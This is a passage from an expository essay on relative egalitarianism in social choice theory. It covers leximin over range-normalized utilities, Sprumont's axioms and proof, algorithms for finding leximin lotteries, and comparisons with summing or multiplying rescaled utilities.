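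Fixing persons 1 and 2 at 0.5 forces F and G to have equal probabilities. If H has probability *q*, person 3 gets 0.7(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0. Leximin therefore selects a fair coin toss between F and G.

At least one weight is always positive, so each round fixes at least one person's score, and *n* people need at most *n* rounds. Gangam and colleagues also prove that the final scores are unique. For example, (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4) cannot both be optimal, because a coin toss between them would give both people 0.6, raising the lowest score from 0.4.

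Rounding errors can break the procedure. In *Leximin Approximation*, Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) give the example of two people sharing one unit, where the computer returns 0.49 each instead of 0.5. Either person could then have 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the procedure finds nobody whose utility it can hold fixed and may never finish. They instead maximize the lowest utility, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on, without reducing any sum already achieved. This method doesn't need to identify whose utility can't be raised further, and it always finishes, even with an inaccurate solver.

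### Using a utilitarian solver to find the leximin lottery

A more serious difficulty is that there may be too many options to list. There are about 95 trillion ways to divide 20 indivisible goods among five people, and the linear programme needs a probability for each.

Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, prove that we can find the leximin lottery without such a list if we have a utilitarian solver, a program that maximizes weighted sums of utilities. Their method again uses a dual problem. The dual has a modest number of variables, from which the method calculates a weight for each person, but it has a constraint for every option. Each constraint requires the weighted sum of people's utilities from that option to be at most 1. The solver can check all these constraints at once by finding the option with the highest weighted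 sum. The method calls the solver repeatedly with different weights and ends with a lottery over a manageable number of options.

The guarantee also covers imperfect solvers. If the solver always achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible weighted sum, the method produces a lottery that leximin ranks at least as high as any other lottery with everyone's expected utility multiplied by α. An exact solver therefore gives an exact leximin lottery. The running time is polynomial in the number of people and the solver's running time.

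This is surprising because maximizing the total utility is often much easier than maximizing the lowest. If each person's value for a bundle of goods is the sum of their values for the items, we can maximize the total by giving each item to whoever values it most. Finding the single division with the highest minimum is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If lotteries over divisions are allowed, the highest minimum expected utility can be found quickly.

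The theorem requires that utilities are never negative, that some option gives everyone 0, and that the solver still works when we multiply each person's utilities by a different constant. Range-normalized utilities meet the first condition, and we can meet the second by adding an imaginary option that gives everyone 0, which doesn't change anyone's range or the best lottery. To normalize the utilities, we also need to find each person's best and worst options. We can find a person's best option by running the solver with all the weight on that person. Finding the worst option is a separate problem, but it's easy when people are dividing goods and care only about their own share, because the worst outcome is to get nothing.

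*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a leximin method already used in practice. A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who deliberate on a policy question. Organizers draw the panel from a pool of volunteers, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. Among the panels that meet the quotas, the algorithm finds a lottery that maximizes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer, then the second-lowest, and so on.

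If each volunteer wants only a seat, and some permissible panels include them while others don't, their chance of selection equals their range-normalized utility. The algorithm then applies relative egalitarianism exactly.

Flanigan and colleagues tested the leximin algorithm on ten real pools of between 70 and 1,727 volunteers, and it took between one second and 67 minutes. In the largest pool, each volunteer would have had a 6.4% chance of selection if chances were equal. An older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while the lowest chance under leximin was 2.6%. In the median pool, the older algorithm gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than leximin gave to anyone. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits such panels, had used the leximin algorithm to select more than 40.

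### Tiny differences can reverse the ranking

Suppose two people have scores of (0.5, 0.9) under option P and (0.5 + *e*, 0.6) under option Q. If *e* is 0, leximin prefers P because 0.9 is higher than 0.6. If *e* is positive, however small, it prefers Q. This makes leximin discontinuous. Maximin is continuous and is indifferent between P and Q when *e* is 0, but only because it ignores the 0.3 difference between the second person's scores.

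The jump matters in practice because the scores come from people's answers about gambles, and few people could say whether they are indifferent at a probability of 0.5 or 0.501. Under leximin, that difference could leave someone else worse off by almost a third of their range.

One remedy is to ignore small differences, but then leximin no longer ranks every pair of options. In a 2023 paper, Hartman and colleagues compare three options with sorted utilities (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). Exact leximin puts (2, 20, 30) first because its lowest utility is highest. If we ignore differences of up to 1, both (2, 20, 30) and (1, 40, 60) still beat (1, 10, 15), but neither beats the other.

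A related problem is that no function can assign a number to every possible list of scores so that a higher number always means a higher leximin rank. Endriss credits this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. If such a function existed for two people, it would have to give (*a*, 0.9) a higher value than (*a*, 0.6) for each number *a* between 0 and 0.5, leaving a gap between the two values. Gaps for different values of *a* can't overlap, because both pairs with the larger *a* must rank above both pairs with the smaller *a*. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 0.5, but there are fewer.

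If scores only come in whole hundredths, a weighted sum can rank outcomes this way. With three people, we can multiply the lowest score by 101², the second-lowest by 101 and the highest by 1, and add them up. The scores then work like the digits of a number, where no increase in the later digits can make up for a decrease in an earlier one. But lotteries can produce scores that are arbitrarily close together, and no fixed set of weights is lopsided enough for all of them, so the procedure for finding the best lottery needs several steps.

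### Absolute priority for the lowest score

Suppose one option gives one person a score of 0.30 and a hundred others a score of 1, while a second option gives the first person 0.31 and everyone else 0.32. Leximin ranks the second option higher, and would even if there were a million others. Any gain to the person with the lowest score outweighs any losses to any number of people who remain above that person.

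The size of the gain can't matter because leximin depends only on which of two scores is higher. Squaring everyone's scores would change the gaps between them but not the ranking of outcomes.

Some people might accept such strong priority in a conflict between two people but not in one between a single person and a crowd. This compromise is hard to maintain. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider an axiom requiring society to side with the worse-off person whenever only two people are affected and the same one is worse off under both options. They call it "extremist" and prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies it along with the Pareto principle, anonymity and a version of Arrow's independence that allows comparisons of utility levels.

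The example shows how the axiom leads to the conflict with the crowd. The lowest person's score rises from 0.30 to 0.31 in a hundred steps of 0.0001, and each step lowers a different person's score from 1 to 0.32. Each step affects only two people and counts as an improvement under the axiom. If every step is an improvement, so is the whole sequence.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, ask whether we can give the worse off some priority, but not absolute priority, without adding up benefits across people. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, prove that two conditions together rule out this seemingly attractive middle position. The first is that tiny gains to well-off people, however many there are, never justify a much larger sacrifice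 by the worst-off person. The second is that copying the whole population several times over never changes how society ranks two outcomes. Anyone who accepts both conditions must accept maximin, even when a tiny gain to the worst off imposes large losses on any number of others.

Egalitarians have a good reply to the objection that leximin is extreme. Critics who reject absolute priority for the worst-off must either let enough tiny gains outweigh one person's severe loss or give up a principle that looks harmless. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire study in which a majority of participants rejected both absolute priority and letting enough tiny gains outweigh a severe loss. This is evidence against leximin as an account of what people believe, but it doesn't provide an alternative that satisfies the other principles.

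However, one can object to the example without adding up losses across people. Each of the hundred others loses 0.68 so that one person can gain 0.01, and even one such loss looks too large for the gain. An egalitarian can answer that people's complaints should depend on how much they end up with, not on how much they lose. Everyone who loses still has 0.32, which is more than the worst-off person has under either option. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether levels or losses matter, and rejecting aggregation doesn't settle it.

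### The worst-off person may not be the poorest

Relative egalitarianism defines the worst-off person as the one furthest from their own best option, as a fraction of their own utility range. That person may be comfortable by any ordinary standard, whereas arguments for giving priority to the worst off usually rely on cases of poverty, illness or danger.

Suppose a city's budget pays for a night shelter but not the permanent housing that a homeless man wants most, which leaves him at 0.5. It also pays for a smaller opera house than a millionaire hoped for, which leaves her at 0.4. If everyone else stays above 0.5, the rule would rank this budget below one that raised the millionaire to 0.41 and lowered the homeless man to 0.42.

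A gain of 0.01 can also matter far more to one person than to another, as with Lena and Ravi in the ambulance example.

So a defender of relative egalitarianism can't just reuse the argument for helping the poor. A more suitable defence is that the rule shares out concessions. Someone with a score of 0.3 has given up 70% of the distance between their worst and best options, and it seems unfair to ask that person to give up even more so that others can give up less. This defence fits Sprumont's picture of a benevolent third party settling a dispute, but it supports absolute priority less well than an appeal to need does. If a hundred people go from giving up nothing to giving up 68% so that one person can give up 69% instead of 70%, the concessions are more equal, but almost all of the change is people losing what they wanted.

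## Sprumont's axioms and the proof that they single out the rule

Absolute priority for the lowest score is hard to defend directly, but Sprumont derives it from axioms that don't mention the worst-off. He proves that the relative leximin rule is the only aggregation rule that satisfies five axioms: Anonymity, the Pareto principle, Separability, Preference for Compromise and Independence of Inessential Expansions. The theorem derives both the 0-to-1 scale and leximin from these axioms instead of assuming them, so anyone who rejects the rule has to reject an axiom or the framework in which Sprumont states them.

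### The framework

Sprumont starts with a fixed group of people and an infinite set of possible options. A problem consists of a finite subset of these options, called the acceptable set, and each person's preferences over all lotteries on that subset. These preferences must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but are otherwise unrestricted. An aggregation rule gives a complete social ranking of the lotteries for every problem. The ranking depends only on these preferences, not on utility numbers or on preferences over anything outside the acceptable set.

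The social ranking doesn't have to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the relative leximin rule violates them. When two people disagree about two options, the rule ranks the options equally but ranks a coin toss between them above both. A society that followed expected utility and ranked the two options equally would rank the coin toss equally with them.

The ranking of two options can also change when the acceptable set grows. A society that strictly favours compromises must allow this. In Sprumont's earlier example with three options, adding *c* made *b* a compromise, so *b* could no longer be tied with *a*.

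### Pareto and Anonymity

The Pareto principle covers lotteries as well as single options. It implies that society is indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, and the proof uses this implication at almost every step.

Anonymity requires the social ranking to stay the same when people swap preferences. A rule that satisfies it cannot favour Ada because of who she is. It also cannot give her extra weight because she is ill or poor, except so far as her preferences reflect this.

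### Compromises, including bad ones

Preference for Compromise applies when some people strictly prefer outcome *a* to outcome *b* and everyone else strictly prefers *b* to *a*. A third outcome, *c*, is a compromise if everyone finds it strictly better than whichever of the two they like less, and nobody finds it better than whichever they like more. The axiom requires that society not rank *c* below both *a* and *b*.

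Suppose Ada wants a holiday on the coast and Ben wants one in the mountains. A lakeside cabin that each likes nearly as much as their favourite is a compromise, but so is a motel that Ada finds very slightly better than the mountains and Ben very slightly better than the coast. If the coast scores (1, 0) and the mountains (0, 1), the motel might score (0.01, 0.01), and under the axiom, society cannot rank the motel below both holidays.

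Sprumont justifies the axiom on the grounds that compromise is desirable when people's preferences conflict, but acknowledges that *c* may be a compromise only in a "very poor" sense, since moving to it may help the supporters of the move much less than it hurts the opponents. The axiom depends only on the order in which each person ranks the three outcomes, not on the distances between them.

The compromise only has to be at least as good as the worse of the two extremes, but if society ranks the extremes equally, it must be at least as good as both. The coast and the mountains are tied in this example, so the motel must be at least as good as either.

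Sprumont thinks society should go further and rank a compromise strictly above at least one of the extremes. This stronger requirement follows from the weaker version together with the other axioms, so it doesn't need to be a separate axiom.

### Options that change nobody's best or worst

Independence of Inessential Expansions applies when the acceptable set grows but everyone keeps the same preferences over the old lotteries. If no one considers any new option better than their old best or worse than their old worst, society must keep its ranking of the old lotteries.

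For example, suppose Ada and Ben add a city break that scores 0.9 for both of them. It will probably become society's first choice, but under the axiom it can't affect how the coast compares with the mountains, or how either compares with a coin toss. But a holiday in a war zone would give both people a new worst option, so the axiom would allow the old ranking to change. Adding option D, which reversed the ranking of A and C in the earlier example, was an expansion of this kind.

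Sprumont sees no "compelling ethical reasons" to insist on this axiom. Its main justification is convenience, because the social ranking then changes only when what is available changes fairly radically. Sprumont also calls the focus on best and worst outcomes somewhat ad hoc, though hard to avoid.

Peitler and Schlag (2024) give a more principled reason for a very similar axiom in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. They think the ranking of two options should depend on context, so a theory must say which other options are relevant. If a new option is within everyone's existing range, each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the old options, and Peitler and Schlag treat it as irrelevant to how the old options compare. They present this openly as a normative judgement about what may matter. That seems the right way to present Sprumont's axiom too, since so much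 of the proof depends on it.

### People with no stake in a comparison

Under separability, the social ranking of two outcomes can't depend on the preferences of people who are indifferent between them. Suppose Cem joins Ada and Ben. He is indifferent between the coast and the mountains, but he dislikes cities. If he came to like cities and stayed indifferent between the other two, the social ranking of the coast and the mountains would have to stay the same.

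The usual reason for this condition is that the choice should be up to those it affects. The condition has a long history in social choice theory, and Sprumont adapts it from a 1952 paper by Marcus Fleming.

An egalitarian who cares about the gaps between people might object to separability. If Cem is doing very well under both outcomes, one that leaves Ada and Ben far behind him may seem worse than it would if he were level with them. Separability prevents this concern from affecting the ranking, because Cem's position is the same under both outcomes.

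### Why only the scores can matter

The proof first shows that it makes no difference what the options are. It takes any problem and adds a twin of each option, with everyone indifferent between the two. The twins change nobody's best or worst, so society keeps its ranking of the originals. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent between each original and its twin, so it must rank the twins in the same order. Removing the originals doesn't change anyone's best or worst either, so the twins keep this order when they are the only options.

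Two problems with the same pattern of preferences therefore get the same ranking, even if one concerns holidays and the other tax codes. Social choice theorists call this property neutrality. If the two problems share some options, Sprumont first replaces the options in one problem with entirely new ones, then replaces those with the options in the other. This is possible because there are infinitely many options to draw on.

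A similar argument shows that only people's scores matter. Suppose society prefers an option with scores of (0.3, 0.8) to one with scores of (0.6, 0.5) in one problem, but has the opposite preference between two options with those scores in another. By neutrality, we can assume that the problems have no options in common. We can then combine all the options into one large set and give people preferences under which each option keeps its old score. Nobody's best or worst changes, so both of society's rankings must still hold in the large set. But everyone is indifferent between the two options that score (0.3, 0.8), and between the two that score (0.6, 0.5). By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent within each of these pairs too, which contradicts its opposite rankings in the two problems.

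Merging more than two problems rules out longer cycles in the same way. Society must therefore apply a single ranking of lists of scores to every problem.

This argument has one gap. Someone who is indifferent between all the options in a problem has no range, so we can't merge that problem with one in which the same person has a preference. Sprumont closes the gap with Separability, which lets us replace the indifferent person without affecting the comparison between two options. The replacement ranks those two options joint first and a third option lower, so everyone now has a range.

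The preferences in the merged problem may be nothing like people's actual preferences. Ada might consider the choice of holiday trivial compared with that of tax code, but in the merged problem her favourite holiday and her favourite tax code are equally good. The framework permits this because it admits every combination of preferences, and because Ada's real opinion of tax codes can't affect a choice between holidays. This is how the assumption that everyone's range counts the same enters the theorem, although no axiom states it.

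The consequences can be terrible even before Preference for Compromise comes in. Peitler and Schlag retell an example by the economist David Pearce, in which society has to choose between two outcomes for five children:

- Under *x*, four children get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies a long and terrifying death from an illness.
- Under *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth recovers.

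If these are the only options, *x* scores (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and *y* scores (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). By Anonymity, the scores for *y* are exactly as good as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). By the Pareto principle, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) is better than (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so society must choose *x*.

This conclusion uses only the Pareto principle, Anonymity and Independence of Inessential Expansions, so it applies to relative utilitarianism as much as to relative egalitarianism. Changing one's view about equality therefore doesn't save the fifth child. One can avoid the conclusion by changing the acceptable set, either by declaring *x* inadmissible or by also measuring preferences over outcomes in which one of the other children dies, but both changes have the drawbacks already seen in the ambulance example.

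### Why the lowest score comes first

The next step is to show that society must prefer whichever outcome has the higher minimum score. Suppose an outcome gives two people scores of (0.4, 1). By Anonymity, its mirror image, (1, 0.4), is equally good. Person 1 ranks (0.41, 0.41) above (0.4, 1) but below (1, 0.4), and person 2 does the reverse. So (0.41, 0.41) is a compromise between the two outcomes, and society must rank it at least as high as one of them. Since the two are tied, society must rank it at least as high as both.

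It is strictly better than both extremes. The same argument shows that (0.405, 0.405) is at least as good as either one, and (0.41, 0.41) is better than (0.405, 0.405) by the Pareto principle.

The argument works because (0.41, 0.41) gives each person more than 0.4, which is each person's lower score under the two extremes. A score of 0.4001 each would also work. It doesn't matter that person 2 loses 0.59 in moving from (0.4, 1) to (0.41, 0.41) while person 1 gains only 0.01.

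Some outcomes give a person more than either extreme does, so they don't count as compromises. For these, we can lower that person's score to the higher of the two extremes and apply the argument to the resulting outcome. The original outcome is even better, by the Pareto principle.

The axiom is harder to apply with three people because it requires that nobody be indifferent between the extremes. Person 3 is indifferent between (0.4, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4, 0.9), so we can't compromise between those two directly. Sprumont instead adjusts the scores slightly and makes one compromise after another. The example below uses this method to show that society must prefer 0.43 for everyone to (0.4, 0.9, 0.9).

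| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| K | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| L | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| M | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| N | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

K and L are both better than J, because each rearranges J's scores among the three people and then raises them all a little. M is a compromise between J and K, so it is at least as good as one of them. Since K is better than J, M is at least as good as J either way. N is a compromise between L and M, which are both at least as good as J, so N is too. The argument would still work if N gave everyone 0.425, so the Pareto principle makes N strictly better than J.

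From J to N, person 1 gains 0.03 and the other two lose 0.47 each. Larger groups need a longer chain, with one more compromise for each extra person. In a conflict between one person and a hundred others, a hundred compromises are enough to give the one person absolute priority.

### How much depends on the poor compromises

A coin toss between (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4) gives each person an expected score of 0.7. So (0.41, 0.41) is much worse for both people than the coin toss, yet the axiom ranks it above either outcome of the toss.

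If the axiom were weakened to cover only compromises that everyone likes at least as much as a coin toss between the extremes, relative utilitarianism would satisfy all five axioms. The coin toss has a total score halfway between the extremes' totals. Any such compromise has at least that total, so it can't have a lower total than both extremes. The theorem therefore depends on applying the axiom to compromises that leave at least one person worse off than the coin toss would.

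Requiring society to prefer a fair coin toss to a one-sided outcome is also not enough to single out the rule. Ranking outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's scores meets this requirement, since a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets about 1.41 and each extreme gets 1. This ranking satisfies the other four axioms, and it places any genuine lottery between two opposed outcomes strictly above the worse of them. But it gives 1.63 to (0.4, 1) and 1.28 to (0.41, 0.41), so it doesn't give the lowest score absolute priority.

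The egalitarian conclusion therefore comes from Preference for Compromise, because the axiom accepts even very poor compromises. The obvious reason for society to rank the motorway motel at least as high as the coast is that the motel leaves nobody at the very bottom of their scale. That reason is already egalitarian, so a utilitarian who sees the example will simply reject the axiom. The theorem has more force against people who like compromise in general but find leximin too extreme, because they have to say which compromises are too poor to count.

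A theorem by Peitler and Schlag supports this diagnosis. They combine their version of the expansion axiom with the Pareto principle, Anonymity, a form of Arrow's independence and the requirement that society follow expected utility. If there are enough possible options, the only rule that satisfies all five is to add up the scores. Their axioms lead to the same 0-to-1 scale as Sprumont's but a different way of combining the scores. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, use different axioms to obtain a family of rules on this scale that draws on both utilitarian and egalitarian ideas.

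### From the lowest score to the whole list

Separability completes the proof by dealing with ties. Suppose society is comparing (0.4, 0.6, 0.9) with (0.4, 0.5, 1). Person 1 is indifferent, so Separability lets us change that person's preferences without changing society's ranking. We change them so that both outcomes score 1 for person 1, which gives (1, 0.6, 0.9) and (1, 0.5, 1). The lowest scores are now 0.6 and 0.5, so society prefers the first outcome here and therefore in the original comparison too.

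The lowest-scoring people may differ between the two outcomes, but Anonymity lets us first sort each list of scores from lowest to highest. If the next-lowest scores are also equal, we can remove them in the same way and continue, which is the leximin procedure.

A longer proof in Sprumont's 2009 working paper shows that the other four axioms alone give the lowest score absolute priority. With two people, they also imply Separability. Separability is therefore needed only to break ties when there are three or more people. The egalitarian who cares about where Cem stands can reject it, but must still accept that any increase in the lowest score outweighs everything else.

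Sprumont shows that a condition weaker than Separability is enough for the tie-breaking. Under this condition, if society would strictly prefer *a* to *b* when Cem is indifferent between all options, it must still strictly prefer *a* when he is indifferent only between *a* and *b*.

### Rules that violate just one axiom

Each of the five axioms is necessary. For each one, Sprumont describes a rule that violates it but satisfies the other four.

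| Axiom violated | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pareto principle | Rank all lotteries equally |
| Anonymity | Follow person 1's preferences, and use person 2's to break ties, then person 3's, and so on |
| Preference for Compromise | Rank lotteries by the sum of people's scores |
| Independence of Inessential Expansions | Apply leximin to the share of lotteries that each person finds no better |
| Separability | Rank lotteries by the lowest score, and break ties by the sum of the scores |

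Ranking all outcomes equally is a rather trivial way to violate the Pareto principle, so Sprumont also suggests applying leximin to people's dissatisfaction (1 minus their score) instead of their scores. This rule prefers outcomes in which the least dissatisfied person is as dissatisfied as possible. It doesn't quite work, because it ranks (1, 0.5) below both (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though (1, 0.5) counts as a compromise between them. Ranking all outcomes equally is still enough to show that the other axioms don't imply the Pareto principle.

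The last rule in the table violates Separability because its choice between two outcomes can depend on the score of someone who is indifferent between them. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 score (0.4, 1) under one outcome and (0.5, 0.6) under another. If person 3 scores 1 under both, the second outcome wins because its lowest score is 0.5, against 0.4 for the first. If person 3 scores 0.3 under both, the lowest scores are tied, and the first outcome wins with a total of 1.7 against 1.4.

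### Measuring utility by counting lotteries

The rule that violates Independence of Inessential Expansions is the most interesting of the five, because it is egalitarian but uses a different scale. A person's utility from an outcome is the proportion of all acceptable lotteries that the person considers no better than it. A utility of 0.7 means that the person finds the outcome at least as good as 70% of those lotteries. This measure doesn't require comparing utilities between people, and it gives no special role to anyone's best and worst outcomes.

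If the coast and the mountains are the only options, it gives the same numbers as range normalization. A coin toss is at least as good as half of the lotteries for both Ada and Ben, so each gets 0.5.

If we add a hotel in the foothills that scores 0.2 for Ada and 0.8 for Ben on the ordinary scale, the lotteries over the three options form a triangle with one option at each corner. The lotteries that Ada prefers to a coin toss between the coast and the mountains fill the corner nearest the coast. This corner extends 50% of the way along the side towards the mountains and 62.5% of the way along the side towards the hotel, so it covers 0.5 × 0.625, or about 31%, of the triangle. The other 69% of lotteries are no better for Ada than the coin toss, so her utility for the toss is about 0.69. For Ben, the lotteries no better than the toss are the ones in the corner nearest the coast, so his utility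 is about 0.31.

Adding the hotel changes the best lottery between the coast and the mountains from a fair coin toss to one that gives the coast a probability of only 37%, which brings Ada and Ben back to about 0.5 each. But the hotel is within both people's utility range, so Independence of Inessential Expansions requires the ranking to stay the same. The measure changes because the hotel resembles the mountains, so including it adds many lotteries that Ada dislikes and Ben likes.

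Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, use the same measure in a solution for two people, which selects the outcome that maximizes the lower of the two people's shares. In one example, the two people have opposite favourites and each scores a third option below 0.5, so no efficient lottery gives that option any chance. It still affects the result. If it scores 0.4 for person 1 and 0.1 for person 2, this solution gives person 1's favourite a probability of about 55%, while relative egalitarianism would choose a fair coin toss.

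One advantage of Echenique and Núñez's approach is that nobody has to find out what the two people want. In their procedure, one person proposes a set of outcomes, and the other either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first person must choose. Under fairly mild conditions, if both people act strategically and know each other's preferences, the procedure leads to exactly the outcomes that their solution recommends.

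However, the result depends on how one measures the size of a set of outcomes. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can make almost any efficient outcome the recommended one, so long as neither person is already fully satisfied. Sprumont's example uses the ordinary uniform measure on lotteries, but that choice would need its own defence.

Sprumont gives another rule that violates only the expansion axiom. It divides preferences into two types, for instance those that sort the options into at most two levels and those that sort them into more. Before applying leximin, it squares each person's score once for every other person whose preferences are of the second type. Adding an option in the middle of someone's range can change that person's type, and therefore everyone else's scale. The rule shows that the other four axioms allow a person's utility to depend on other people's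 preferences.

### Could a weaker independence axiom do the same work?

The case for Independence of Inessential Expansions is thin, so an axiom that is easier to defend would be better. An obvious candidate is Dhillon and Mertens's Independence of Redundant Alternatives. It requires the ranking of the old lotteries to stay the same if, for each new option, there is a lottery over the old options that everyone finds equally good. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends this condition to decisions in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

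The hotel in the foothills is redundant in this sense, because Ada and Ben are both indifferent between it and a lottery with a 20% chance of the coast and an 80% chance of the mountains. The city break that scores 0.9 for both is not redundant, because Ada is indifferent between it and a 90% chance of the coast, Ben is indifferent between it and a 90% chance of the mountains, and no single lottery can offer both chances. Independence of Inessential Expansions covers both options, but Independence of Redundant Alternatives covers only the hotel.

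The weaker axiom is easier to accept, because a redundant option gives people nothing they couldn't already have. It is also strong enough to exclude the share-of-lotteries measure and to prove neutrality. But Sprumont shows that it is too weak to single out relative egalitarianism when there are two people.

The counterexample first finds the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's scores. It then raises each person's scores to the power of that person's score under this lottery, and applies leximin to the results. If the coast and the mountains are the only options, a coin toss maximizes the product. Both exponents are then 0.5, so the ranking is the same as before.

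Suppose a villa becomes available that scores 1 for Ada and 0.6 for Ben. The villa maximizes the product of their scores, so Ada's exponent becomes 1 and Ben's becomes 0.6. A coin toss between the coast and the mountains gives Ada 0.5 and Ben 0.66 on the new scales, and the best lottery between these two options shifts to a 59% chance of the coast. This shift violates Independence of Inessential Expansions, because the villa changes nobody's best or worst score. But the rule satisfies the weaker axiom, because a redundant option adds no new combination of scores, so it can't change which combination has the highest product.

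This rule satisfies Separability with two people but not with more. Cem's preferences help determine the exponents for Ada and Ben, even when he is indifferent between the outcomes they disagree about. So with three or more people, Separability might exclude every counterexample. Sprumont left open whether it does, and called the question "seemingly difficult".

Nobody appears to have answered this question. Dhillon and Mertens's characterization of relative utilitarianism gives some reason for optimism, because it uses Independence of Redundant Alternatives alongside a condition related to Separability. But it also requires society to follow expected utility, which excludes many of the rules that a proof for relative egalitarianism would have to deal with.

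The closest later result is negative, but it concerns a different set of axioms. Peitler and Schlag adapt Sprumont's counterexample to show that their characterization of relative utilitarianism fails if they weaken their independence axioms to cover only redundant options. Their alternative rule adds up people's scores with unequal weights. Each person's weight is 1 plus their score under the lottery that maximizes the product of these weights. The counterexample works for any number of people, but with three or more, the rule can violate Separability in the same way as Sprumont's, since Separability isn't among their axioms. A positive answer to Sprumont's question would still be valuable, because the 0-to-1 scale could then be based on an axiom with a better justification than convenience.

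## Comparison with adding or multiplying the rescaled utilities

Someone who accepts the 0-to-1 scale still has to choose how to combine the scores. Relative utilitarianism adds them, while the Nash product, which comes from John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, multiplies them. In the example with options A, B and C, these two rules and relative leximin lead to three different choices if society can use lotteries.

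| | Scores | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| A with probability 1/6, C with 5/6 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.5) | 1.83 | 0.222 | 0.5 |

A has the highest sum. No lottery has a higher one, because a lottery's sum is an average of the sums of the options it might select. Relative leximin picks C, which has the highest minimum. The product is highest for a lottery that selects A with probability 1/6 and C with probability 5/6.

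Shifting probability from C to A one percentage point at a time shows where the 1/6 comes from. The first point raises the scores of persons 1 and 2 from 0.6 to 0.604, or about 0.67% each, and lowers person 3's score from 0.6 to 0.594, or 1%. Together the gains outweigh the loss, so the product rises. With each further point, the percentage gains shrink and the percentage loss grows. When A's probability reaches 1/6, another point would bring gains of 0.6% each and a loss of 1.2%, so the product stops rising.

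### What one person's loss can buy

The sum depends only on the sizes of the gains and losses. Moving from C to A, persons 1 and 2 gain 0.4 each and person 3 loses 0.6, so the total rises by 0.2. The main argument for adding is that society never gives up a larger total benefit to get a smaller one.

A condition in Marchant's *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* expresses the same idea in numbers of people. If each member of one group prefers *x* to *y* by a tenth of their range, and each member of another group prefers *y* to *x* by their whole range, then ten people in the first group balance one in the second. Marchant claims only that this condition makes clear what utilitarians are committed to, not that it is compelling.

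"Benefit" here means movement along a person's own scale, so the argument assumes that everyone's range matters equally. Relative leximin requires a similar assumption to compare levels, but adding rescaled utilities also requires it to compare the sizes of gains and losses.

Multiplying the scores gives equal weight to equal proportional changes, so doubling one person's score makes up for halving another's. For example, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 balances lowering someone else from 1 to 0.5. This gives priority to people with low scores, but a large enough loss to others can outweigh their gains. The exception is a score of 0, which makes the whole product 0 whatever the other scores are.

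The three rules differ most when one person disagrees with a large group. Suppose 99 of 100 friends want to eat at a Thai restaurant and one prefers an Italian one. Maximizing the sum means they go to the Thai restaurant for certain. Under relative leximin, they toss a fair coin, which gives everyone a rescaled utility of 0.5. Maximizing the product gives the Thai restaurant a probability of 99%, the same as letting a randomly drawn friend choose.

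Relative leximin gives everyone an equal chance of getting what they want, while the product gives everyone equal influence over the chances. The product's answer looks more reasonable here, because relative leximin would still toss a fair coin if 99 million people wanted Thai food and one wanted Italian. In relative leximin's defence, the product gives the person who wants Italian only a 1% chance, and would give them even less in a larger group.

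Both rules guarantee each of *n* people a score of at least 1/*n*. Relative leximin does so because a lottery that picks a person at random and selects their favourite option already gives everyone at least 1/*n*.

The lottery that maximizes the product gives each of the *n* people a score of at least 1/*n*. To see why, take any other option and divide each person's score under it by their score under the lottery. These ratios can't average more than 1, or shifting a little probability to that option would raise the product, so they add up to at most *n*. If the option is a person's favourite, they score 1 under it, and their ratio is 1/*u*, where *u* is their score under the lottery. No ratio is negative, so 1/*u* is at most *n* and *u* is at least 1/*n*. Maximizing the sum doesn't guarantee this, since person 3 scores 0 under A.

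Peitler and Schlag give a policy example that shows the same differences. A monopolist sells to students and adults, and the government must decide whether to let it charge them different prices. With two prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. With one, everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, totals $71,250 with two prices and $82,500 with one, so the usual economic measure favours a single price.

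Peitler and Schlag instead score each person on a scale from 0, at a price so high that they buy nothing, to 1, at a price equal to the cost of production, which is zero here. With separate prices for students and adults, everyone scores 0.25. A single price lowers students to about 0.06 and raises adults to about 0.33. The sum of scores is higher with two prices if students make up more than about 29% of consumers, and the product is higher if they make up more than about 16%. Under relative leximin, two prices are better even if there is only one student.

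The three rules disagree only because the losers get no compensation. If adults paid students between $7,500 and $18,750 in total, both groups would be better off with a single price, and all three rules would favour that arrangement.

### Why everyone's score should have the same weight

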